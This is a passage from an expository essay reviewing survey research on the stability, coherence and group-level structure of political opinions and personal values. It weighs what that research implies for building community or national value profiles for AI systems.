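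But the calculation can't distinguish vague questions from non-attitudes, because the model treats any part of an answer that doesn't last between interviews as error. A public in which 40% have firm opinions and 60% answer by coin toss would produce correlations of 0.4 between all three pairs of interviews, and so would a public in which everyone has a firm opinion but the question has a reliability of 0.4.

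Converse had anticipated the complaint about bad questions. He searched the interviews for people who had raised a subject unprompted, then checked the stability of their answers to the set question on it. Their answers were substantially more stable than the general public's, and began to approach the stability of party loyalty. He argued that a question can't just be badly written if it works well for people who care about the subject, and that people who find it baffling may find the political debate baffling too.

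Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to reduce the error by averaging each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy. If the errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out. For example, if each question measures the same opinion with a reliability of 0.4, averaging four of them raises the reliability to 0.73, and averaging 25 raises it to 0.94.

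Ansolabehere and colleagues found that stability rose steadily as they added questions, and could approach that of party identification, which typically correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 from one survey to the next in the American panels. They also found that people who knew a lot about politics were only a little more stable than those who knew little, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15. This is roughly what one would expect if the questions were at fault, because a bad question should make everyone's answers less stable.

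### Why averaging can't settle it

Averaging answers to several questions reduces random variation, whatever its source. In the earlier example, 30 people have firm opinions and 70 toss coins. If each of the 30 takes the same side on every question about the economy, the correlation between two interviews is 0.30 for a single question, 0.63 for an average of four questions, and 0.91 for an average of 25. The other 70 people still have no opinion. Their coin tosses average out to near the middle of the scale, and the 30 people at the ends produce nearly all the correlation.

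Researchers can get around this by looking at different kinds of people separately, since averaging would not make a group's answers stable if everyone in it answered at random. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argue that earlier researchers had separated people by the wrong kind of knowledge. Knowing which side takes which position might help someone answer a question about health insurance, while knowing general facts about politics might not. Converse thought most voters lacked this knowledge of which positions go together.

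Freeder and colleagues' main example is a panel that answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and aid to Black Americans and other minorities. Respondents also said where they thought the presidential candidates stood on these issues. The researchers counted a respondent as placing the candidates correctly on an issue if they put the Democrat to the left of the Republican in both years.

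Averaging the answers to the four questions raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. Knowing the candidates' positions made a large difference to the correlation, but general political knowledge made little difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable.

| Issues placed correctly | Share of respondents | Correlation, 1972 to 1976 |
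|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.36 |
| One | 25% | 0.55 |
| Two | 13% | 0.54 |
| Three | 20% | 0.79 |
| All four | 8% | 0.88 |

All these correlations are for the average of four questions, so they already include any increase from averaging. The 0.88 figure comes from a few dozen people at most, but the pattern held in other American and British surveys. In those surveys, the average correlation was 0.34 for people who placed the parties or candidates wrongly on all four issues and 0.82 for those who placed them correctly on all four.

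Asking more questions would probably not have closed the gap between the most and least knowledgeable respondents. Freeder and colleagues split respondents by general knowledge, using the same 25 economic questions from 1992 and 1996 as Ansolabehere and colleagues. In the most knowledgeable fifth, the correlation between 1992 and 1996 answers rose from 0.49 with one question to 0.86 with all 25. In the least knowledgeable fifth, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52. The least knowledgeable group was clearly less stable, but its correlation would have stayed at zero if people had answered at random, so Converse's division between people with fixed opinions and people with none looks too sharp.

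These comparisons need care because people who know the parties' positions also tend to hold more extreme views, and a wider spread of true opinions raises a correlation even if everyone's answers contain the same amount of error. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured how far answers moved. Across 48 questions, the average answer moved by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. Within the same person, answers moved by about a quarter of a point less on issues where that person knew the parties' positions. Because this compares people with themselves, differences in age, education or how carefully people fill in surveys can't explain the result.

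Freeder and colleagues also found that, on most issues, people who knew where their party stood but disagreed with it had views that fluctuated almost as much as those of people who didn't know. They take this as further evidence against measurement error as the explanation, since it should affect people equally whether or not they agree with their party.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because mistakes in answering could have produced some of the gap that Freeder and colleagues found, even if nobody's opinion changed. Suppose that 90 people in 100 always agree with their party, 10 always disagree, and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten. In the first survey, 82 people appear to agree and 18 appear to disagree, but half of those 18 really agree. In the second survey, 89% of the apparent agreers give the same answer again, but only 50% of the apparent disagreers do.

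This argument is part of the basis for Freeder and colleagues' estimate that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, which Coppock and Green cited as a measure of constraint. Freeder and colleagues first calculated that 25% to 50% of the public belonged to groups whose answers correlated at 0.70 or more. They then lowered the range because only 70% to 80% of people who know the parties' positions on an issue also agree with their own party. The higher range may be safer. Both ranges come mostly from economic questions asked in the 1970s and 1990s, and Freeder and colleagues expect stability to rise as the American parties grow apart and their positions become easier to learn. In Britain in the mid-1990s, where party differences were clear, about 60% of the public had stable attitudes by the first method.

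### People who are of two minds

People's answers may also change when the question is clear and they have thought about the issue. Zaller and Feldman proposed in 1992 that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer a survey question from whichever ones come to mind. A person might think that government health insurance would help a sick relative, but also that it would raise taxes and that governments run things badly. If they have just paid a hospital bill, the first thought may decide their answer.

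Suppose someone has ten considerations about a policy, six in favour and four against. Each time they are asked, three come to mind at random, and they go with the majority. They will support the policy two times in three, and their answers in two separate surveys will match only 56% of the time, even though their considerations haven't changed. With eight considerations in favour and two against, the answers will match 88% of the time.

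Converse considered a version of this idea but rejected it for the housing question. It would fit his figures only if everybody were either certain or perfectly torn, with nobody leaning 60 or 80% one way, and he found that absurd. But he accepted that he couldn't rule it out for the other questions, where people might be spread across the range from torn to certain.

Averaging answers to several questions makes these people look more stable too, because each extra question brings more of their considerations to mind. Freeder and colleagues point out that the added stability could come from reducing measurement error, sampling more considerations, or cancelling out the guesses of people who don't know the parties' positions. Nobody has yet worked out how much comes from each.

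The difference affects what a profile can record. A person with six considerations on one side and four on the other has a real leaning. A single answer is poor evidence of it, but asking repeatedly would gradually show it. Repetition doesn't help if the person is guessing, because there is no leaning to find. If the question is vague, a better question would help more than asking the same one again.

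### Lasting and temporary change

None of these explanations involves people changing their minds permanently. Converse's comparison of the first and third interviews suggested that people rarely did, and Kiley and Vaisey (2020) turned that comparison into a general test in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used it to compare two broad theories of how culture changes. In the "active updating" theory, people revise their views in response to new experiences, and the revisions last. In the "settled dispositions" theory, people form a baseline early in life, and later events move them away from it only temporarily.

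Kiley and Vaisey used three-wave panels from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, with interviews about two years apart. For each of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, they predicted people's third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1 - \phi)\beta y_1$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and $\phi$ is the weight on the second. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers predict the third equally well and $\phi$ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts it better and $\phi$ moves toward 1.

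For most questions, $\phi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change, and among the rest it was usually rare. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If every change had been temporary, about half of them (129) should have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably a little low, because some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and the others split evenly, then 37 people really changed, which is still under 2% of the sample.

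In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis using all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, giving 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, or had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should last.

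The word "settled" is slightly misleading, because the settled dispositions theory also fits someone who tosses a coin at every interview, since their answers show no lasting change. The test distinguishes temporary from lasting change, but it can't show whether people have firm opinions. For that we need $\beta$, which would be close to zero if everyone were guessing.

If members of a group answer differently two years later, they probably haven't moved to a lasting new position, so their changed answers don't necessarily make a profile of the group out of date. But four years is a short time, and both studies include only adults. Kiley and Vaisey found that on some questions, including affirmative action and whether most people can be trusted, those under about 30 were more likely to make lasting changes. The views of a community that recruits many young people could therefore change faster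 than these averages suggest, even apart from the effect of members joining and leaving.

### Which answers are the most stable?

Answers about identity and public behaviour tend to last. In Kiley and Vaisey's results, party affiliation was more consistent than other political items and more likely to show lasting change, because few people switch parties but those who do usually stay switched. Churchgoing also shows lasting change, probably because new churchgoers make friends at church who help them keep going.

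Opinions on policy vary much more in how consistent they are. Americans answer questions about abortion, gay marriage and legalising marijuana fairly consistently, but their answers about how much the government should spend on particular things are among the least consistent. Freeder and colleagues found that even people who disagreed with their party had stable views on abortion, marijuana, women's rights and the busing of children to desegregate schools. People can have feelings about these issues without much political information, which fits what Converse saw in the 1950s.

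Gay rights also stands out among these issues. Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change in the answers to all six of their questions about it, at a time when leading Democrats, including Barack Obama, were coming out in favour of gay marriage. A 2006 profile of an American community's views on gay marriage could have been badly out of date by 2014. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but that seems to be mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

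The evidence is mixed on whether values are as stable as Kim and colleagues assume. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) followed Germans who were 21 on average in 1990. It tracked four broad values that psychologists often measure: openness to change (independence and new experiences), conservation (security and tradition), self-enhancement (success and power), and self-transcendence (concern for others).

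The correlations between the first two surveys were 0.55 for openness, 0.46 for conservation and 0.43 for self-enhancement. Between the last two, when the participants were in their forties, they rose to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.64. Self-transcendence was initially the least stable value, even though participants rated it the most important on average in 1990, so rating a value as important does not guarantee that people will keep the same rank on it later.

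The figures for young adults are not much higher than those for single policy questions in the American panels, and even the later figures for young adults are a little below those for party identification. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ in their questions and intervals, and the German figures include measurement error too. But the figures give little reason to assume that value scores are much more stable than opinions. Freeder and colleagues also cite evidence from Ansolabehere and colleagues that general predispositions about policy are less stable than views on specific issues. One would expect the reverse if people derived their views from lasting principles.

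*Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) examined two panels with more than 22,000 people and found no compelling evidence that stable opinions were substantially more principled than unstable ones, although researchers have usually assumed that stable opinions come from deeper values. Party loyalty could make an opinion just as stable. If a community gives the same answer on immigration year after year, a developer can reasonably expect it to give that answer again. But the developer can't infer from this alone that its members hold an underlying value, such as security, that would also decide their views on policing.

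## Can people be coherent in their own way when the public shows little structure?

An opinion that doesn't follow from a widely shared principle may still make sense to the person who holds it. Someone might oppose abortion, the death penalty and most wars because all three take human life. In American politics, the first position belongs to the right and the other two to the left, so a researcher who expects opinions to follow the left-right divide would call this person inconsistent.

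Low correlations across a population can't rule out that most people are coherent in their own way. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, on taxes and abortion, and 25 of them give each of the four possible combinations of answers. The correlation is zero. This could happen because nobody sees a link between the two subjects. It could also happen if 50 people pair the liberal answers with each other and the conservative answers with each other, while the other 50 judge both questions by how much the government should intervene, and so pair lower taxes with legal abortion and higher taxes with restrictions on it. Everyone would then be following a strict rule, but the two rules would produce opposite correlations that cancel out.

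Converse rejected the idea that most of the public had personal belief systems of this kind, because so many people gave different answers when asked the same questions again. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each answer is unstable and what the stable part consists of.

### Splitting an answer into three parts

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, estimated both. They used a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions in early January 2014 and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each question offered a range of specific policies, with the status quo in the middle, the typical positions of the two parties on either side of it, and more extreme policies beyond those. Specific options help because two people with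 the same view may tick different boxes on a vague scale from "agree" to "disagree".

Their model treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

$$y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $y^*_{ijt}$ is the position behind person $i$'s answer to question $j$ in interview $t$. The first part is shared ideology, where $\theta_i$ is the person's place on a single scale common to all the questions and $\beta_j$ is how strongly question $j$ depends on that place. The second part, $\nu_{ij}$, is the person's own deviation on that question, which stays the same in both interviews. The last part, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, is whatever changes between interviews. For example, a person who is left-wing on most subjects but wants less immigration in both January and February has a stable personal deviation on immigration.

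Averaged over the 13 questions, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, stable personal deviations for 42% and instability for 45%. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) So about three quarters of the stable variation was unrelated to ideology. If answers reflected only a shared ideology and random error, a person's two answers to the same question would correlate at about 0.14, the same as their answers to two different questions. These estimates put the correlation between two answers to the same question at 0.56.

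Converse was therefore right that people's answers are very unstable, but wrong to conclude that few real opinions lay behind them. For instance, people had clear and lasting views about immigration and marijuana that their other opinions barely predicted. Views on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care, which all concern the size of government, depended most on ideology. Answers about trade unions were both unstable and unrelated to people's other answers, which suggests that many people had no opinion on unions.

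The 42% is an average, not the share of people with firm personal opinions. A minority with very firm views and a majority who guess could produce the same figure, as in Converse's own account of his panel. The gap between surveys was only six weeks, so some people may have remembered their first answers. Someone who misreads a question the same way twice will also appear to have a stable personal opinion. Broockman chose prominent issues, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect that on more obscure ones both stable parts would shrink and instability would grow.

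### How well other opinions can predict a new one

These shares limit how well anyone can predict a person's opinion on one issue from their opinions on others. Suppose all questions depend on ideology equally, so that each has an ideological share of $\lambda = 0.14$. Then $k$ answers on other issues predict this share of the variance in a new answer:

$$R^2 = \lambda \times \frac{k\lambda}{1 + (k-1)\lambda}$$

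The fraction is how accurately the $k$ answers measure the person's place on the shared line. For ten answers it is 1.4 / 2.26, or 0.62, so the answers predict 0.14 × 0.62, or about 9%, of the variance. With more answers the fraction approaches 1, so $R^2$ can never exceed 14%. The person's earlier answer to the same question predicts much more because it also contains their personal deviation. It correlates with the new answer at 0.56, so it predicts 0.56 squared, or 31%, of the variance.

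The last column of the table converts these figures into guesses about which half of the population a person falls in on the new question, assuming the underlying positions follow a bell curve.

| What you know about the person | Variance predicted | Correct guesses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50 |
| One answer on another issue | 2% | 54 |
| Ten answers on other issues | 9% | 60 |
| Their exact place on the shared line | 14% | 62 |
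| Their answer to the same question six weeks earlier | 31% | 69 |

One earlier answer on an issue therefore predicts someone's view of it better than any number of answers on other issues, at least if the issues share only one line. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second line, the ideological share rose from 14% to 24%, and the share from personal deviations fell by the same amount. Marble and Tyler found no gain from a second line when they tested their models on answers they had left out, so 24% may be too high. But even 24% is less than the 31% from a single earlier answer.

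Politicians are much easier to predict. Broockman had asked state legislators some of the same questions, and on those, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. By the same formula, ten answers from a legislator would predict about 51% of the variance in the next answer. The method can therefore find a strong shared ideology in people who have one.

Political knowledge makes a smaller difference. Lauderdale and colleagues split citizens in half by their answers to eight factual questions. Ideology accounted for 23% of the variation in the more knowledgeable half and 12% in the other, while instability accounted for 38% and 51%. The remainder, stable personal deviations from the shared ideology, was nearly the same in both halves, at 39% and 37%. So these deviations can't be explained only by people not having learned what the parties stand for.

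The two halves also had different lines. Opinions on guns and unions best predicted the other opinions of less knowledgeable people, but were some of the worst predictors among more knowledgeable people. A single line for the whole public therefore mixes at least two ways of combining opinions, and some of what looks personal might be a pattern that many people share.

### Several logics in one public

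The sociologist Amir Goldberg introduced a method for finding such patterns in *Mapping shared understandings using relational class analysis* (2011) and tried it out on musical tastes. Relational class analysis uses ordinary survey answers to group people by how their opinions relate to each other, regardless of which side they are on. Two commentators who disagree on every issue belong in the same group if they agree about which positions go together.

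The method compares people by the gaps between their answers. Suppose three people rate their support for health care reform, affirmative action and gay rights from 0 to 1. The first gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. They disagree about all three policies, but the method counts their patterns as similar because both set gay rights against the other two, with gaps of the same size in opposite directions. The third person gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which matches the first on two policies but forms a different pattern, with hardly any gaps. The method calculates this similarity for every pair of respondents and divides the resulting network into groups with similar patterns. Researchers can then calculate correlations within each group.

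*Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics* (Baldassarri and Goldberg, 2014) applied the method to the American National Election Studies from 1984 to 2004 and found three groups.

| Group | Share of respondents | How their opinions fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | 33.7% | Closely, along the usual liberal-conservative line |
| Alternatives | 41.0% | Economic and civil rights views go together, but moral views are separate or opposed |
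| Agnostics | 25.3% | Weakly, on every subject |

The largest group, the alternatives, combined opinions in a way that neither party represents. In 2004, alternatives who opposed abortion were likely to favour redistribution and affirmative action, while those who supported abortion rights were likely to oppose both. The same three groups appeared throughout the two decades.

Sorting people this way can also reveal relationships that cancel out in the whole population. For example, income and moral conservatism were uncorrelated among all respondents, but ideologues with high incomes tended to be morally conservative, while alternatives with high incomes tended to be morally liberal.

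Strong correlations within the groups are weak evidence that people follow different logics, because sorting people into groups partly creates those correlations. In the example of taxes and abortion, a researcher could put the 50 people with two liberal or two conservative answers in one group and everyone else in another. The two answers would then correlate perfectly in both groups, positively in the first and negatively in the second, even if all 100 people had answered by tossing coins. The effect is weaker with dozens of questions, but it doesn't disappear. Boutyline makes the related objection that the early studies never clearly defined the shared patterns they were meant to find, so nobody could convincingly show that the method found them.

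Baldassarri and Goldberg have some evidence that doesn't come from the sorting itself. Among people who regularly attended religious services, those with high incomes were more than twice as likely as those with low incomes to be ideologues rather than alternatives. Among people who never attended, those with high incomes were 10% less likely. The alternatives tended to be "rich and secular" or "poor and religious", and Baldassarri and Goldberg argue that these conflicting interests lead people to understand politics differently.

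But the same pattern would appear if religion shaped people's moral views, income shaped their economic views, and nobody connected the two. A poor churchgoer would oppose abortion for one reason and favour redistribution for another, and the method would classify them as an alternative. Their views would be reasonable and perhaps lasting, but a change of mind about abortion would give us no reason to expect a change of mind about redistribution. Baldassarri and Goldberg acknowledge that survey data alone can't show the thinking behind a pattern. Their surveys also recorded each person's opinions only once, so they don't show whether people would be classified the same way if they answered again.

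Another drawback of the groups for a developer is that people with the same logic can hold opposite values. The alternatives therefore combine opinions in the same way but have no common position that a model could adopt.

### Connections within one person

Researchers can learn more about how individuals think by following the same people over time. They can then test whether a person's opinions on two issues change together, instead of whether people who hold one opinion also tend to hold the other.

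The answers to these two questions can differ. People who want more money for the police than most may want less for welfare than most, which gives a negative correlation between people. But in a recession the same people might want to cut both, and in a boom they might want to increase both, which gives a positive correlation within each person. As Hamaker (2024) shows in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, the correlation in an ordinary one-time survey is a mixture of the two. If stable differences between people make up a share $s$ of the variance in both answers, then

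$$r = s\,r_{\text{between}} + (1 - s)\,r_{\text{within}}$$

If $s$ were 0.7 and the correlation were 0.3 between people and −0.1 within them, the survey would show a correlation of 0.18. A reader couldn't tell from that figure that the two opinions tended to move in opposite directions in the same person.

Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, separated correlations between people from correlations within the same person over time, using Dutch and US panel surveys that covered between six months and ten years. Most of the variation in political beliefs came from stable differences between people. Between-person correlations were larger than within-person correlations, and for some pairs of items the two had opposite signs. Correlations measured at a single time were closer to the between-person ones. The usual survey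 evidence therefore describes how people differ from each other, but provides little information about how any one person's beliefs are connected.

This supports the objection to Converse's method, but it doesn't show that people have hidden belief systems, since the correlations within people were the weaker ones. It also doesn't show that they lack them, because a correlation within a person can be calculated only if that person's opinions change, and someone with a complete and perfectly settled philosophy would give the same answers every year.

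Brandt has therefore asked people directly which opinions they think go together, as he explains in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*. Participants see pairs drawn from 10 or 11 political attitudes and judge how likely someone who holds one is to hold the other. In one version they judge this for the average American, and in another they imagine holding the first attitude themselves. After 70 to 100 of these ratings, Brandt can draw a separate network for each participant. The points are attitudes or identities, such as being a Republican, and the links show how closely the participant thinks they are connected.

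The networks are somewhat related to people's actual opinions. Participants tended to take similar positions, whether liberal or conservative, on issues they saw as connected. Those with similar networks also answered separate policy questions with a similar logic, even if they took opposite sides. People who knew more about politics, followed it more closely or identified more strongly with a party had networks more like the standard American packages.

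Grossmann suggests that people may just be reporting what they see around them, and Brandt concedes that this is probably part of what the ratings capture. The concession matters because knowing which opinions go together in the average American is very close to what Converse meant by knowing "what goes with what", and a person can know both packages of opinions without accepting either. However, Brandt recalls that the correlation with general political knowledge was only about 0.3, so the ratings must measure more than political knowledge.

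Personal networks might also explain why Coppock and Green found that persuading people on one issue left their other opinions unchanged on average. If some people think two policies belong together and others think they conflict, persuading both groups to support one policy could raise support for the other in the first group and lower it in the second, leaving the average unchanged. Grossmann reports that Brandt's networks help predict how opinions change. If that holds up, some dynamic constraint exists that group averages don't show. To use it, a developer would have to find out how each member connects the issues.

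### Do a person's values form a circle?

The best evidence for structure within individuals concerns broad values rather than policies. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values and arranged them in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who pursues self-direction will often have to break with convention, which makes it hard to pursue conformity as well.

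This theory describes what happens within a person, but Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, point out that researchers have mostly tested it by comparing people. Those comparisons show that people who care more than others about self-direction tend to care less than others about conformity. They don't show that any one person's ranking of the ten values fits the circle.

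A technique called unfolding tests this more directly. It starts with each person's ratings of the ten values and puts both people and values on one map, so that each person is close to the values they rate highly and far from the ones they rate low. A computer moves the points around to make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{v}\left(\delta_{pv} - b\,d_{pv}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta_{pv}$ is how unimportant value $v$ is to person $p$, $d_{pv}$ is the distance between the person and the value on the map, and $b$ adjusts the overall scale. The technique doesn't assume that the values form a circle. If people often rated opposite values as equally important and neighbouring ones very differently, the map would not show a circle.

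Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report results from five samples: 327 psychology students and 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 people representative of the British population, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. In the maps of all five samples, the values formed a circle with the people scattered inside it. The maps used each rating's difference from that person's own average, which removes the difference between people who rate everything highly and people who don't.

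A circle by itself proves little, because Borg and Bardi warn that almost any data will produce a neat ring of values with the people bunched in the middle if researchers convert ratings into distances carelessly. The order of the values is much harder to get by accident. Ten values can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, counting mirror images as the same, and the maps largely reproduced the order that Schwartz predicted.

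In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well Schwartz's circle fits individuals, using ratings from 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries. They measured how badly a map of the ten values fitted the ratings, with 0 as a perfect fit, and compared this with the fit after shuffling each child's ratings among the values. Among the 1,999 Polish adolescents, a map drawn from the sample's own answers had a misfit of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for shuffled answers. With the values fixed in Schwartz's positions, the misfit was 0.23, only slightly better than shuffling. The fixed circle did not beat the shuffled answers by more than 0.04 in any sample. Young people's values clearly have some structure, but Schwartz's circle describes it only roughly. Adults may fit it better, since older children generally fitted better than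 younger ones.

Daniel and colleagues also found that children who fitted the map poorly changed their values more in later surveys. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.40 when fit was measured against the map drawn from each sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when it was measured against the theoretical circle. They suggest that inner conflict may drive people to change. But careless answering could produce the same result, because a child who ticks boxes at random will fit the map poorly in the first survey and give different answers in the second. The correlation therefore can't settle the old dispute over measurement error, which arises here too.

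When values do change, they seem to keep their structure. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found in *The structure of intraindividual value change* that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. This looks like the dynamic constraint that Coppock and Green couldn't find between policies. Researchers often score each value relative to the person's average, so a rise in one value forces a fall somewhere else, but not necessarily in the conflicting values.

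So people may well be coherent about their values, and in much the same way, since one map fits a whole sample and people differ mainly in where they stand on it. But these shared patterns can't explain most of the stable personal opinions that Lauderdale and colleagues found. If a value such as security led people to similar conclusions about immigration, policing and pensions, opinions on those issues would be correlated, and the model would count what they share as ideology. The 42% is what remains after ideology is taken out. It could still come from values if people applied them differently, with one person's concern for security leading them to support stricter borders and another's leading them to support better pensions. In that case, a developer who knew someone's values exactly would still have to ask about each policy.

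## How much do members of a group agree with one another?

If people organise their values in much the same way and differ mainly in where they stand, a national or religious profile makes sense only if people in the same group stand closer to each other than to outsiders. The between-group share, which came to 20% for the two parties in the earlier example, measures this:

$$\text{between-group share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

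Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the group averages around the overall average, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of members' answers around their own group's average. Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10. The country averages are 6 and 5, and the standard deviation within each country is 2 points. Each average is half a point from the overall average of 5.5, so the variance between countries is 0.25. The variance within each country is 2 squared, or 4. The between-group share of the total variance is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%.

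The share also measures how well a person's group predicts their answer. If the share is 10%, the group predicts 10% of the variance in answers. In the American survey that Lauderdale and colleagues used, a person's answers on ten other issues would predict about as much, and their own answer to the same question six weeks earlier would predict about three times as much.

### What a small share looks like

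The table shows what different shares mean for two groups of equal size. All but the last column assume that answers follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups. The last column is for a yes-or-no question on which the two groups combined split evenly.

| Between-group share | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one | "Yes" answers in each group |
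|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 | 82% | 63% | 61% and 39% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 74% | 68% | 66% and 34% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 76% | 72% and 28% |

With a share of 5%, the groups are hard to tell apart. Someone guessing a person's group from one answer would be right about 59 times in 100. But a profile can easily make these groups look like opposites. On the yes-or-no question, a modal target would record "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, even though 39% of each group disagrees with the entry for their group.

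Measurement error makes observed shares too small. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a group's average, but they add to the variation among its members. If a question has a reliability of $\rho$, the share for the underlying opinions is the observed share divided by $\rho$, so an observed 10% becomes 20% when the reliability is 0.5. Like Achen's correction, this one assumes everyone has an opinion to measure.

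The share can be low whether members agree or disagree. If 95% of people in every country say that honesty matters, the share is zero and nearly everyone agrees. A national profile would then be accurate, but no different from a universal one. If every country splits evenly on nationalising the railways, the share is also zero, but a national profile would be wrong about half the population. Community-level alignment works best for groups whose members agree with each other and differ from everyone else.

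### How much countries differ

Countries rank broad values similarly, on average. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average value rankings among representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the ranking for all cultures combined.

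Those averages show that countries resemble each other, but they don't show whether the people in them do. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined both in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, using three datasets that each measured values differently: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. The datasets covered about 169,000 people in total.

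Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere mostly agreed that values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence are highly important. These values are like honesty in the example above. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that people share within a country but not with people elsewhere. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong.

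Fischer and Schwartz checked for two effects and ruled them out as explanations for their results. The first is that people may judge themselves against their neighbours. Someone in a very obedient society might call themselves only moderately obedient because everyone around them is more so, which would hide a real difference between countries. The second is that people in some countries may prefer the ends of a scale, whatever the question.

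*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier research typically found that a person's country explains, on average, only 2% to 12% of the variation in individuals' values. For a yes-or-no question in two equal-sized countries, 2% would mean a 57–43 split in one and 43–57 in the other, and 12% would mean 67–33 and 33–67.

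Countries differ more over religion, sexuality and attitudes to outsiders than over economic values, so a national profile is more informative on some subjects than on others. Countries also differ in their policies and party systems in ways that a list of ten abstract values can't capture.

Smaller groups don't necessarily have more distinctive values. Differences between ethnic groups account for only about 1% to 2% of the variance in people's answers about cultural norms in the World Values Survey. Groups that differ in education or religious denomination usually have very similar values too, with their ratings overlapping by more than 90% on average. By the calculation used for the table, a 90% overlap means that differences between groups account for less than 2% of the variance.

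Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* provides some indirect evidence on political parties. It compares the values of 20,464 people in the European Social Survey with expert ratings of the parties they voted for. Values shared 8% of their variance with a party's position on cultural questions, which runs from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist, and 4% with its position on economics. These figures measure how closely voters' values are related to party positions, not how much of the variation in values lies between parties. But they would probably be much higher if each party's voters had clearly distinct values.

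### The case for national culture

Defenders of national culture accept that individuals vary a great deal, but they don't think it matters. Welzel (2021) argues in *Nationology* that culture is collective by definition, so nobody should judge it by differences between individuals. He compares a nation to a gravitational field in which people and subcultures orbit the centre at different distances but mostly stay within a limited range. Averaging removes the random part of what individuals say and leaves the centre, an effect Welzel calls the "miracle of aggregation".

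Welzel's evidence comes from the World Values Survey. When researchers average individuals' answers by town or region, differences between nations account for most of the variation in those averages. In five large countries, the averages of various internal groups cluster by nation. Welzel also reports that ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groups explain a negligible amount of variation beyond what nations explain.

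Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose countries account for 10% of the variance between individuals, and towns in the same country differ only by chance. A survey interviews 100 people in each town. If the total variance is 1, the variance between countries is 0.1. The other 0.9 shrinks to 0.009 in the town averages, because averaging 100 people divides it by 100. Countries then account for 0.1 / 0.109, or 92%, of the variance between town averages, even though a person's country is still a poor guide to what they think.

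*Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the confusion to two traditions with different goals. One studies how culture shapes the individual mind, and the other, which Geert Hofstede pioneered, studies differences between societies. A chatbot talks to individuals, so the small share is more relevant for predicting what a user wants. But the differences between averages can still matter to individuals. If 61% of one country and 39% of another favour a law, the first may pass it and the second may not, and the result affects everyone in each country.

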